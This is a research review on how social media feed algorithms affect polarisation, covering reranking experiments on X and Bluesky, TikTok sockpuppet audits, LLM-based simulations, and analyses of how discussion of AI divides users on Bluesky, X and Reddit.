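### Less hostility, same sources

Researchers can avoid depending on a platform by changing the feed after it leaves the platform's servers. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their algorithmic feed, had a language model score the posts, and reordered them before they appeared on screen.

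The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) used a model to check posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A political post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About 32 per cent of the posts participants saw were political, and a third of those were hostile, so about one in ten of all the posts they saw was hostile.

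Piccardi and colleagues ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 participants, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for the next seven. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91 per cent in the first experiment and rose by 23 per cent in the second.

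Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimated that a change of this size equals about three years of the long-term rise in partisan dislike in the United States. In small surveys inside the feed, participants who saw less hostility also reported less anger and sadness, but these effects had gone by the final survey. Participants did not use X measurably less, and 74 per cent said they had noticed no effect on their experience.

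In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi called the study strong and the result "surprisingly clean", but the size of the effect is uncertain. The true gain in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. Oddly, a 91 per cent cut and a 23 per cent increase moved feelings by about the same amount.

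The experiment with added posts more closely matches an echo chamber, since it gave people more angry material from their own side. It supports part of what Keuchenius and colleagues suspected about the Dutch dispute over Zwarte Piet, that hostile talk within a camp deepens dislike of the other. It may also help explain why the Facebook experiment found no effect. Nyhan and colleagues changed whose posts people saw but cut uncivil posts by only about a tenth, and the tone of political posts may affect people more than their source does. This is a guess, because the platforms, years and sample sizes also differed. Piccardi and colleagues note that showing people more content from the other party reduced polarisation in one earlier experiment and increased it in another.

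Bluesky lets outsiders supply their own feeds, and a team led by William Brady used this to run an experiment in the weeks around the 2024 election. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes how they assigned 2,000 American partisans for eight weeks to a chronological feed, one that imitated the engagement-based ranking of the large platforms, or one that gave less weight to politically extreme users. According to Northwestern University (2026), the engagement-based feed amplified posts that were moralising, emotional and about conflict between groups. The feed that gave less weight to extreme users reduced this amplification without making people enjoy their feed less.

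Nature's *Peer Review File* (2026) records the doubts of referees who read the plan before the experiment began, when the intended sample was 1,600. One warned that feed experiments usually find effects on attitudes well below 0.10 standard deviations, the smallest effect the planned study could reliably detect, and that other researchers had needed samples at least ten times as large. Another objected that participants would use new, anonymous accounts without their friends or colleagues, so they would care less about their reputations than people normally do online. These doubts apply more to the findings on attitudes than to those on amplification, which the researchers could observe directly in the feeds.

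More artificial experiments can better isolate the effect of the ranking rule. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate* (2026) reports an experiment in which Jason Burton and colleagues compared engagement-based ranking with alternatives, including a random order. They found that simple changes to the rule affected the beliefs people formed.

### Turning the algorithm on

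Guess and colleagues could only test removing an algorithm, since nearly everyone on Facebook already had one. X let users choose between a "Following" tab, which was chronological in 2023, and an algorithmic "For you" tab. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to test both adding and removing the algorithm without X's involvement. They paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one.

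Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both tabs, so the researchers could compare the two feeds for the same person at the same time.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
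| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The first two rows classify posts by their politics and the other three by who posted them, so the two sets overlap. The algorithm favoured popular posts. Those it showed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. It also cut news organisations' share of posts by more than half.

The algorithm's effects only partly fit the idea of a filter bubble. The algorithm tilted political content to the right overall. Conservative posts rose from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent of political content among Democrats, who therefore saw slightly more of the other side, and from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent among Republicans and independents. However, the algorithm also showed each group more posts from activists on its own side.

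People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some questions than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching in the other direction produced no comparable change. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

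Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed newcomers posts by conservative activists, and some newcomers followed those activists. Of those who switched the algorithm on, 11.7 per cent followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who left it off. Posts from the accounts they followed then also appeared in their chronological feeds. In the small group who ran the extension at the end, people who had switched the algorithm on had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not.

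If this is right, the usual division of responsibility between users and algorithms is misleading. Bakshy and colleagues (2015) attributed most of the narrowing on Facebook to users' own friends and clicks. On X, the algorithm influenced which accounts users followed, and those follows would look like the users' own choices to anyone who began observing later. The same effect on Facebook would also explain why turning off its algorithm had no effect on opinions, though an experiment on X cannot confirm what happened on Facebook.

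People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in hard news, and they may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as a wish for control. Reweighting the sample for the measured differences did not remove the asymmetry. Sample size does not explain it either, since the comparison that found no effects had 3,759 participants and the one that found effects had 1,206. Most participants self-reported whether they had kept to the assigned tab. The results seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents. They describe X in 2023 under Elon Musk, although Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier work which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company.

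### Automated accounts on TikTok

Experiments with real users measure the platform's effects together with those of the users' own preferences and behaviour. Audits can avoid this by replacing users with automated accounts, known as sockpuppets. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 sockpuppets that appeared to be in the United States. Most had a position for or against one of four things: the belief that the earth is flat, vaccination, action on climate change, or right-wing politics in the United States. Cooking served as a neutral comparison.

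Each account spent a day searching for its topic and watching videos that suited its position. It then scrolled through TikTok's "For You" page for 15 days, or nine days for a small group of accounts that watched both sides of US politics. A language model read each video's description and audio transcript and judged whether it matched the account's interests. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest. On 350 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95 per cent of the time and the position at least 90 per cent.

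Pecher and colleagues tracked over time what share of videos matched each account's interests, what share of those covered the polarising topic rather than cooking, and which side the polarising videos took. TikTok adapted to the accounts' interests, but usually much more strongly for cooking than for contested subjects. For vaccines and climate change, it tended to steer accounts towards neutral videos. US politics was the exception, with strong and growing personalisation. Accounts generally received videos that agreed with their position, but political recommendations drifted towards the left, which the researchers thought might reflect events in the country at the time.

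Michiels and colleagues proposed that a filter bubble forms when recommendations become less varied in any respect, so a feed that fills up with recipes counts as one. The reinforcement of an account's own position is closer to what worried Pariser, and it was strongest where the audience was already divided.

Other audits disagree about which way feeds push users. During the 2024 US election, one team found that X gave left-leaning accounts more left-wing posts and right-leaning accounts more right-wing ones. Another found that TikTok pushed right-wing content even to accounts that had started with left-wing videos. Pecher and colleagues, however, found a leftward drift on TikTok in late 2025. TikTok may have changed, its users may have posted different videos, or the difference may come from the audits' methods.

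*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to tell these apart. The researchers repeated audits from more than three years earlier that tested which actions most influence recommendations. They created pairs of accounts that differed in one respect, such as whether the account liked certain videos, and had each account watch 250 videos in each of four sessions. They also measured the background difference between identical accounts, which receive somewhat different videos.

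The earlier audit found that following an account had the strongest influence. In early 2025, watching a video mattered most, and watching it for longer or more than once increased the effect. Data the researchers requested from TikTok about their accounts indicated that the system may have ignored likes and follows in some of the tests. The follow button did not seem to work properly on the website even for ordinary accounts. Scoring the same data differently could produce completely different conclusions. However, the results held up when the team repeated some tests shortly afterwards, so the method seems reliable over weeks but not over years.

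The two teams share several members. The 2026 audit also used TikTok's website, so some of its likes may not have counted, but its accounts watched their chosen videos in full, which probably counted. The accounts still imitated people poorly, since most users do not finish most of the videos they are shown and few bookmark everything they agree with. The accounts therefore sent TikTok an unusually clear signal.

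### Camps without a personalising algorithm

To measure an algorithm's effect, researchers also need to know how far people would separate without one. No large platform offers that comparison, so Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg simulated it in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025). A language model played each user, with a profile based on a real respondent to an American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow one another. Their feeds combined posts by accounts they followed with widely reposted posts by others, and no system learned what each user liked.

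In Larooij and Törnberg's study, the users still divided into partisan camps. A small number of users received most of the followers and reposts, and those with more extreme views tended to attract more attention. Camps can form when a user reposts something agreeable and follows its author, because that author's posts then fill more of the feed and the next repost is even more likely to come from the same side. Larooij and Törnberg tried six changes, including a chronological feed and a boost for posts from the other party. Most helped only modestly. The chronological feed spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme users.

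The simulation shows that separation can occur without personalisation, but it cannot show how much of the separation on X or Facebook comes from personalisation. The simulated users were language models, which may follow their own side more faithfully than real partisans do. The feed also still used an algorithm, which favoured popular posts from strangers. Because each user's politics came from a fixed profile, the simulation provides no evidence about persuasion.

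### Years of use and whole platforms

The trials on Facebook, X and Bluesky lasted between ten days and three months, and most participants had been using social media for years. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design cannot capture effects that build up over years. They found no difference in how recent and long-standing Facebook users responded to a three-month change, but this is only weak evidence against such effects. If Gauthier and colleagues are right that early exposure determines whom people follow, the most important effects may occur in a user's first weeks on a platform, which trials of established users miss.

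Experiments in which people stop using a platform altogether sometimes find larger effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which people who left Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. Another, during the 2020 election, found a small shift in reported votes away from Trump, but it fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These experiments cannot isolate the algorithm's effect, because people who quit also lose their friends' posts and gain time for other things.

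A trial also changes the feeds of only a few thousand people, while everyone else's stay the same. Iyer points out that participants with chronological feeds often saw posts from friends whose own feeds were still ranked, so the algorithm still influenced them indirectly. People who post for a living would also keep writing whatever the algorithm rewards. If a whole platform abandoned ranking, they might write differently, and the effects could be larger or smaller than in any trial. Even a small average change could matter across more than 200 million people.

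None of these trials or audits measured posts about AI or opinions of it. The closest evidence comes from the TikTok accounts interested in vaccines and climate change, but TikTok handled those two topics so differently that neither result can safely be applied to AI. A more useful hint comes from X, where seven weeks of the algorithm changed people's views on current events but not their party loyalty, which Gauthier and colleagues suggest is too rigid to shift quickly. Many people have formed their opinions of AI only recently, so those opinions may be easier to change than party loyalty.

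Researchers could use existing tools to test how feed ranking affects opinions about AI. The browser extension that Piccardi and colleagues used could use a language model to label posts as for or against AI, then raise or lower the share of each. A custom feed on Bluesky could do the same. Both experiments would need participants whose feeds contain enough posts about AI to rearrange, and these people probably have stronger opinions about AI than most.

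## Posts about AI on Bluesky and X

The best evidence on whether arguments about AI divide users into camps comes from Bluesky, where posts, reposts and follows are public. A group of network researchers captured nearly all activity on the platform from December 2024 to May 2025, missing 69 hours because of shutdowns. They sorted about 43.7 million posts by subject, chose ten political topics and built a repost network for each. The topics included AI, the Trump administration, Elon Musk and the war in Ukraine.

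AI was among the smaller topics. Its network had 169,919 users and 407,215 links, so the average user was linked to about 4.8 others, compared with 62 in the Trump network, which had almost a million users. The AI network also shared few users with most of the others, but this does not show that a separate public discusses AI, because overlap was measured as the number of users in both networks divided by the number in at least one of the two. Even if every user in the AI network had also been in the Trump network, the overlap would have been only 17 per cent.

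### Critics, supporters and the neutral majority

The researchers identified the camps by giving a language model, Mistral 24B, the posts each user had written or engaged with on a topic and asking it whether the user was for, against or neutral. On AI, the model labelled 72 per cent of users neutral, 27 per cent as on one side and 2 per cent as on the other.

The published results label only the largest group, which was neutral. The 27 per cent were almost certainly critics, since the posts about AI consisted of worries and criticisms when the researchers sorted posts by subject. In *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, a forum post about a separate project, Brooks and Dupuis (2025) reported struggling to find any Bluesky posts that clearly treated AI as a force for good. Bluesky's developers met similar opposition in early 2026, when they released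 Attie, an AI tool that helps users build custom feeds. According to *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), Attie soon became the second-most-blocked account on the platform.

On that reading, the network contained about 46,000 critics and 3,400 supporters, or 13 to 14 critics for every supporter.

The table compares AI with the other topics. Its last two columns give the adaptive E-I index (AEI), which rises towards 1 as groups separate. The first is for users grouped by stance. The second is the average over every pair of groups that an algorithm found from the links alone.

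| Topic | Larger side | Neutral | Smaller side | AEI, grouped by stance | AEI, grouped by links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel–Palestine | 59% | 41% | under 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Russia–Ukraine | 71% | 29% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Elon Musk | 80% | 20% | 1% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Trump administration | 82% | 17% | 1% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| TikTok ban | 24% | 67% | 8% | 0.62 | one group only |
| AI | 27% | 72% | 2% | 0.59 | 0.94 |
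| LGBTQ+ rights | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| US–Canada relations | 47% | 46% | 7% | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Los Angeles wildfires | 19% | 77% | 4% | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Diversity programmes (DEI) | 53% | 27% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.78 |

### Weakly polarised by stance

The Bluesky researchers concluded that AI showed notably low polarisation, but their scores give that limited support. AI scored 0.59, in the middle of the ten topics and above LGBTQ+ rights and DEI programmes. At that score, two users on the same side were, on average, 3.9 times as likely to be linked as two users on opposite sides. The figure is 2.6 for LGBTQ+ rights and 1.9 for DEI programmes.

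The researchers judged the AI discussion to be mixed based partly on the size of the neutral group and partly on a diversity score. That score matches the probability that two randomly chosen users who took a side took opposite ones. It is only 12 per cent for AI, compared with 29 per cent for the wildfires and 38 per cent for the TikTok ban, two topics the researchers described in the same terms as AI. Most people in the AI discussion took no clear side, but those who did were nearly unanimous.

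The two sides also differed, with critics loosely clustered and supporters hardly clustered at all. Coleman's index, which is calculated separately for each side, was 0.40 for critics, the larger side, and 0.02 for supporters. If the researchers calculated it across all users, including neutral ones, about 56 per cent of critics' links went to other critics, compared with 27 per cent expected by chance. On the same assumption, about 4 per cent of supporters' links went to other supporters, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance, and the rest went to people who were neutral or disagreed with them.

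The method of assigning stances probably inflates the critics' figure, because the model classified users partly by what they had engaged with. A user who reposts three attacks on image generators is likely to be labeled "against" for doing so, and the same reposts then count as links between critics. Users who write little and repost a lot will tend to get the same label as the people they repost.

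### Sharply divided by links

For their second analysis, the researchers ignored what people wrote and fitted a stochastic block model to each network, a statistical method that groups users with similar patterns of links. The method doesn't have to split a network, and it found only one group for the TikTok ban. For AI it found two, with a score of 0.94 between them. Other topics contained pairs of groups that were further apart, but no other topic had as high an average score. Users in the same group were roughly 30 times as likely to be linked as users in different groups.

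The researchers' figures show that the two groups did not separate critics of AI from enthusiasts. In one group, 93 per cent of users were neutral, compared with 70 per cent in the other and 72 per cent across the whole network. If the two groups together included everyone, the more neutral group had about 9 per cent of the users, or roughly 15,000 people (rounding in the published figures allows anything from 4 to 13 per cent). The other group then contained at least 96 per cent of the people who took any side on AI.

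The high score therefore measures the gap between a small group that almost never took a position and a much larger one where people argued about AI. The stance score measures a different gap, between critics and supporters, nearly all of whom were in the larger group, so both scores can be correct.

Even a score of 0.94 does not mean that a group is sealed off. The AEI is calculated from densities, and a group of 15,000 people can easily have a much higher internal density than a group of 155,000. If users in both groups had the same average number of links, then at a score of 0.94 about 15 per cent of the small group's links would still go to the larger group, and between 1 and 2 per cent of the larger group's links would go to the small one.

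Researchers who work with repost networks often don't check whether the groups they find match opinions. *How Influencers and Multipliers Drive Polarization and Issue Alignment on Twitter/X* (2025) treats a retweet network as a kind of opinion poll, on the usual assumption that retweets are endorsements. Its tweets about the Covid vaccine did divide into proponents and opponents, but it also notes that stochastic block models can produce groups that match no opinion, such as one that collects the most prominent accounts from both camps. The Bluesky researchers similarly note that people in different groups may share an attitude but cluster separately because of how they interact.

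### What might separate the two groups

The Bluesky researchers do not describe the members of the two AI groups, although their appendices contain scores between groups. Language is unlikely to explain the split, because the analysis covered English-language discussions.

The small group may have consisted mostly of people who share news and research about AI without comment. The dates fit this explanation. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) followed posts about five families of AI models from January 2025 to August 2026. The biggest burst came in January 2025, the second month of the other team's data, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. A user who reposted three headlines about DeepSeek and nothing else would appear in the AI network as neutral, and would have no reason to be linked to illustrators complaining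 about stolen work.

Huynh and colleagues also show that Bluesky has communities interested in AI that exist for reasons other than a shared stance on it. They found these communities through starter packs, which are lists of accounts that a newcomer can follow all at once, and sorted the packs by name and description.

| Community | Users | Average number of fellow members followed |
|---|---|---|
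| Artists with a "no AI" stance | 2,398 | 70 |
| AI research and engineering | 1,826 | 103 |
| General AI topics | 1,322 | 99 |
| Activists against AI | 588 | 35 |
| Activists for AI | 349 | 34 |
| Artists who use AI | 277 | 39 |

The researchers and engineers came together because of their work, so a repost network could easily separate them from the artists even if nobody in either community had an opinion about the other. The research community included 8.9 per cent of the pro-AI activists and 3.9 per cent of the anti-AI activists. At least 83 per cent of each activist group belonged to no other group.

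We can't tell from these figures what the two groups in the repost network were. The starter packs contain fewer than 7,000 users, and Huynh and colleagues measured links within each community but not the separation between them. The number of follows is also hard to interpret, because users can follow everybody in a pack with one click, so packs create some of the links that researchers then count. The average pro-AI activist followed about 10 per cent of the others and the average anti-AI activist about 6 per cent, but this difference may not mean that supporters are more tightly knit.

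They mainly wanted to know why each community had started posting about DeepSeek. They fitted a model adapted from epidemiology, in which a user may begin posting because accounts they follow already are, or because of the event itself. Communities that reacted strongly to the event did not always spread the subject strongly among their own members. Several thousand people can post about the same release within a day because they all saw the news, with little influence on one another, so a burst of similar posts is poor evidence of an echo chamber.

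### How far to trust the labels

All the stance figures for Bluesky depend on a language model's labels, and the researchers checked only a selection of these for each topic. They judged the accuracy to be generally reasonable and left a proper comparison with human coders for later. They found that the model did better when it judged several of a user's posts together than one at a time. Most mistakes involved sarcasm or very short posts. The model also tended to label headlines and plain statements of events as neutral, which the researchers thought might or might not be desirable.

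Coding headlines as neutral hides opinions, because people choose which headlines to repost. Someone who shares ten reports of lawsuits against AI companies and no favourable reports has a view that the model may miss. If a third of the users it labelled neutral were in fact critics, critics would make up 51 per cent of the network, and opinion on AI would look much more like opinion on DEI or US–Canada relations.

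Misread sarcasm affects the smaller group, the supporters, most. A critic who writes that a chatbot's latest blunder is "truly the future" might be counted as a supporter. Only about 3,400 users were labelled supporters, so even a low error rate among critics could account for much of the group. If the model mistook 3 in every 100 critics for supporters, about 1,400 of the 3,400 would actually be critics. Their reposts of other critics would make supporters look better connected to their opponents than they are and lower the stance score.

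*A Study of Three Influencer Archetypes for the Control of Opinion Spread* (2024) compares how twelve volunteers and six separate runs of GPT-4 rated the opinions in 25 posts about religion, science and sport. On a scale where 1 meant full support, the average difference between the people and the model was 0.02 for religion, 0.11 for sport and 0.18 for science. Some of the disagreement came from sarcastic posts in strongly negative language. The test was tiny and GPT-4 is now an old model, so these numbers are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. Human coders also disagree about hostile posts, as they did over Zwarte Piet.

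Even perfect labelling would hide mixed views. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* reports interviews with 20 people active on Bluesky and Mastodon, a similar decentralised network, about scenarios in which these platforms might use generative AI. It argues that "pro-AI" and "anti-AI", the terms journalists used to explain the reaction to Attie, are too crude for how people think about the technology. A person might welcome automatic captions and detest generated pictures. Coders with only three labels would have to call that person neutral and group them with someone who has never thought about AI. Interviews with 20 volunteers cannot show how common such views are, but the neutral 72 per cent probably includes many people who hold them.

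### Sorting between platforms

Supporters of AI may be scarce on Bluesky because they post elsewhere. The Bluesky researchers suggest that, in politics generally, people with different views may increasingly use different platforms, so each platform looks calm but opponents seldom meet. A network score cannot detect this because it covers only the platform's own users. If the last 3,400 supporters of AI left Bluesky, researchers could not calculate an AEI for the two sides, even though every remaining user with an opinion would hold the same one.

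In party politics the evidence for sorting is fairly strong. Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, found that Bluesky's users mostly lean left. Ameen and Healey (2026), in *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses*, compared about 1.3 million posts from Bluesky and Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, over the six months before the 2024 election. They rated the news outlets that users cited from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right). The average was −1.34 on Bluesky and +1.25 on Truth Social. Few posts cited a rated outlet, and the posts came from searches for political terms or hashtags, so the figures describe only political discussion on the two platforms. Bluesky's users agree on most subjects but are divided on a few. Quelle and Bovet (2024), in *Bluesky*, studied the network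 of five million users and found division over Israel and Palestine.

Users can be sorted by party without being sorted by their opinion of AI. The Bluesky study found that a user's stance on one topic was generally a poor predictor of their stance on another, which is evidence against the idea that views on AI simply come as part of a set of political views. However, so few users on the platform supported AI that there was little variation in opinions of AI for other opinions to predict.

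Brooks and Dupuis compared opinions of AI on the same two platforms. They collected about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social containing AI keywords, removed those that weren't about AI, and had GPT-5 extract claims from 10,000 posts on each platform. This produced about 34,000 claims. They grouped the claims by subject, kept the 30 subjects that came up often on both platforms, and asked GPT-5 to list the points of agreement and disagreement.

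It found 107 of the first and 102 of the second, though some were duplicates and a few cited posts that meant the opposite. Bluesky users mostly dismissed AI as hype or "slop", ridiculed warnings about superintelligence and often treated using AI as a moral failing. Truth Social users were more divided. Some thought it was all hype, while others quoted Yudkowsky and Soares respectfully. On both platforms people distrusted technology billionaires and feared surveillance and deepfakes. So the two groups disagreed most about what AI can do and whether using it is wrong, and much less about the companies that make it.

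The numbers in this comparison are less reliable. Brooks and Dupuis wrote that 64 per cent of claims on Bluesky were very negative, against 15 per cent on Truth Social. A reader replied that the chart seemed to give both figures for Bluesky, with 64 per cent somewhat negative and 15 per cent very negative, and that Truth Social appeared to have the larger share of very negative claims. Someone apparently from the project answered in the comments that the work was quick and exploratory, and that they were much more confident in the lack of favourable posts on Bluesky than in the other results.

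Even if the difference is real, it does not show that people chose a platform because of AI. Many of those who left Twitter for Bluesky did so for political reasons, and they may have formed their opinions of AI before or after moving. Supporters of AI may also use Bluesky but keep quiet about it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people across platforms and record their opinions of AI before and after they moved. The comparison also omits the platform where AI enthusiasts are easiest to find.

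### X, where the insiders are

Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) describes X as the place where AI researchers, executives and investors announce and argue about their work. They gathered there before Musk bought the company in 2022, and they remain a tiny fraction of its users, but their posts can spread widely. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in a thread about safety concerns that drew more than 100 million views. One person can account for several views, but the audience must have included many people outside the field.

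No known network study measures how separated supporters and critics of AI are on X, as the Bluesky researchers did for that platform. Most research on X examines topics and sentiment. *Communicative AI in the scientific public sphere* (2025), for instance, found mixed sentiment about ChatGPT as a technology and more positive sentiment about its uses. *Global English-language-dominated discourse on artificial intelligence in healthcare* covers 57,880 tweets posted over three years with one hashtag, #AIinHealthcare. It shows who used the hashtag and where they lived, but it may miss critics who never used it, such as hospital workers who think AI is dangerous.

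The closest thing to a network study is about libraries. *Exploring Public Perceptions of Generative AI in Libraries* (Li, Mandaloju and Chen, 2025) analysed 112,046 posts from November 2022 to November 2024, after a language model had removed irrelevant ones. Most were negative, and 73 per cent were reposts. The study mapped who interacted with whom and found that the most central accounts were institutions and a number of individuals who connected otherwise separate parts of the conversation. These connections suggest that the parts were not isolated from one another, but the study did not sort users into camps and measure the links between them.

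Li and colleagues also summarise a 2024 analysis of posts on X, in which people in software and the creative industries were more enthusiastic about generative AI than those in education, law or policy. That finding is now mainly of historical interest, because many artists have since organised against generative AI.

### Fifty hand-picked accounts

For the X part of their project, Brooks and Dupuis started with about 50 accounts, hand-picked as sources of high-quality discussion of AI. They traced whom these accounts followed, then whom those accounts followed, and so on, and ranked each account by how many highly ranked accounts followed it. They used a language model to check, from up to 1,000 of each account's posts, that the account was about AI. They left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, then collected about 400,000 posts from the roughly 740 highest-ranked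 accounts that remained.

The model summarised each account's opinions, and the summaries were grouped into five worldviews. The first is that advanced AI is dangerous but good institutions and engineering can make it safe. The second is that building superintelligence will kill everyone unless governments stop it. The third is that companies should build more powerful systems as fast as they responsibly can. The fourth is that powerful models should be openly available so that a few companies don't control them. The fifth is that current methods are unlikely to lead to general intelligence and that present harms matter more.

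This inventory is useful, and more detailed than a split into "for" and "against". It also shows that a chain of follows starting from one set of insiders reaches people with sharply opposed views, which would be surprising if the camps were completely separate. But it doesn't measure how separate they are, because the five groups come from the text of the posts, and nobody checked whether people in one group follow or repost people in another. An account could be on the list because of a single well-connected follower.

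The choice of starting accounts also limits who can appear. If the 50 had been illustrators, the chain of follows would have led through other illustrators, and the map might have contained hardly any AI researchers. The inventory has no group for artists angry about stolen work or for people who have lost jobs, but this is not evidence that they are rare on X. The limit of 300,000 followers also excludes the largest accounts, including those of most of the executives whose posts other users argue about.

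*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. Bose compared the attention given to posts about the benefits of AI at work and posts about lost jobs, scoring each post by its likes, retweets and quotes. When Bose searched by phrases such as "replaced by AI", the two kinds of post did about equally well, averaging 60 and 55 points. When Bose took posts from 20 hand-picked accounts, ten on each side, the optimists averaged 5,184 points and the others 1,660. All ten optimists, who included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google, had at least 400,000 followers, so Brooks and Dupuis would have excluded them all.

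Bose concluded that keyword searches are too noisy for this question, but the published follower counts suggest a simpler explanation for the gap. The average follower count for the posts about lost jobs is 725,000, which is exactly the count of the largest of the ten accounts on that side, the writer Trung Phan. Unless the figure is a mistake, all 35 posts must have come from Phan's account. On the other side, the average of 6.75 million is only possible if at least four in five posts were Pichai's, so the test mostly compared Pichai's posts with Phan's.

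Bose tried to allow for audience size by dividing each score by the logarithm of the account's follower count, which left the optimists 2.7 times ahead. But the optimists had about nine times as many followers per post, and taking the logarithm shrinks that to a difference of about 16 per cent. Dividing by the follower count itself reverses the result, and the posts about lost jobs then get about three times as much response per follower. The optimists' posts also drew 23 times as many replies, which Bose counts as conversation, though many may have been hostile.

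When Bose repeated the comparison with 647 Reddit posts, the gap did not appear. Bose suggests that the gap may depend on how X spreads posts through individual accounts. Reddit users gather around subjects more than around famous people, so researchers there mostly choose which communities to study, and that choice has its own difficulties.

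## Reddit communities for and against AI

Zhang and colleagues chose their communities from 74 subreddits, 39 of which came from earlier research on general discussion of AI. They found the other 35, which seemed to concern the dispute over AI, through Reddit's search and by following links between communities. For each subreddit, they read the name, the description and 20 posts from across the study period. They counted a subreddit as part of the dispute if its stated purpose was to support, oppose or argue about AI. If the description was vague or out of date, at least 11 of the 20 posts had to do so. They used the same 20 posts to decide which side the community was on.

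The dataset covers 15 anti-AI, four pro-AI and two mixed communities, plus the four busiest general subreddits about AI for comparison (r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI, r/singularity and r/ArtificialInteligence [sic]). It contains all 931,640 posts made in these 25 communities from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 15 June 2026.

The ratio of 15 to four is a poor guide to the relative size of the two sides, because the 17 search phrases included "artists against AI", "ban AI" and "clanker" but none that supporters of AI would obviously use about themselves.

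### What counted as toxic

Zhang and colleagues called a post toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave the discussion. Harsh criticism of an AI company did not count as toxic unless it became insulting. They also labelled each toxic post with one main target, such as AI systems, AI companies, people who support AI or people who oppose it.

Three members of the team separately labelled 766 posts, about half of them from the communities devoted to the dispute. Their agreement on toxicity in those communities was substantial (0.69), and they settled disagreements by discussion. They tested eight language models against these labels and used the best, GPT-5.4-mini, to label the rest of the posts.

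The model flagged 88 of the 112 posts that people had labelled toxic and wrongly flagged 32 of the other 654. Many of the toxic posts it missed were sarcastic or expressed contempt for AI-generated "slop". In the dispute communities, it missed 22 toxic posts and flagged 25 harmless ones, so its estimate of the overall share of toxic posts there should be about right. It identified a different target from the human labellers in 30 of the 88 toxic posts it flagged, but it mixed up the two sides in only five.

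### Who attacks whom

| Communities | Posts analysed | Toxic | Main targets of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI (4) | 14,433 | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI (15) | 41,447 | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed (2) | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally (39.0% and 41.2%) |
| All devoted to the dispute (21) | 64,776 | 30.0% | People on one side or the other |
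| General (4) | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

Multiplying the rates by the shares shows that about 24 per cent of all posts in pro-AI communities attacked people who oppose AI, and about 14 per cent of all posts in anti-AI communities attacked people who support it. Most posts on both sides were not toxic.

The higher toxicity rate for pro-AI communities comes almost entirely from r/DefendingAIArt, which supplied 94 per cent of their posts. Its rate was 37.2 per cent, against 9.8 per cent for the other three pro-AI communities together. When Zhang and colleagues counted each subreddit as one observation, toxicity did not differ significantly between the pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed groups.

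The anti-AI communities also differ in the targets of their toxic posts. In the three largest, r/antiai, r/ArtistHate and r/Ai_art_is_not_art, toxic posts mainly targeted people who support AI. In r/clankers, 84.1 per cent of toxic posts attacked AI systems. The label "anti-AI" may therefore include communities that have no particular human opponent.

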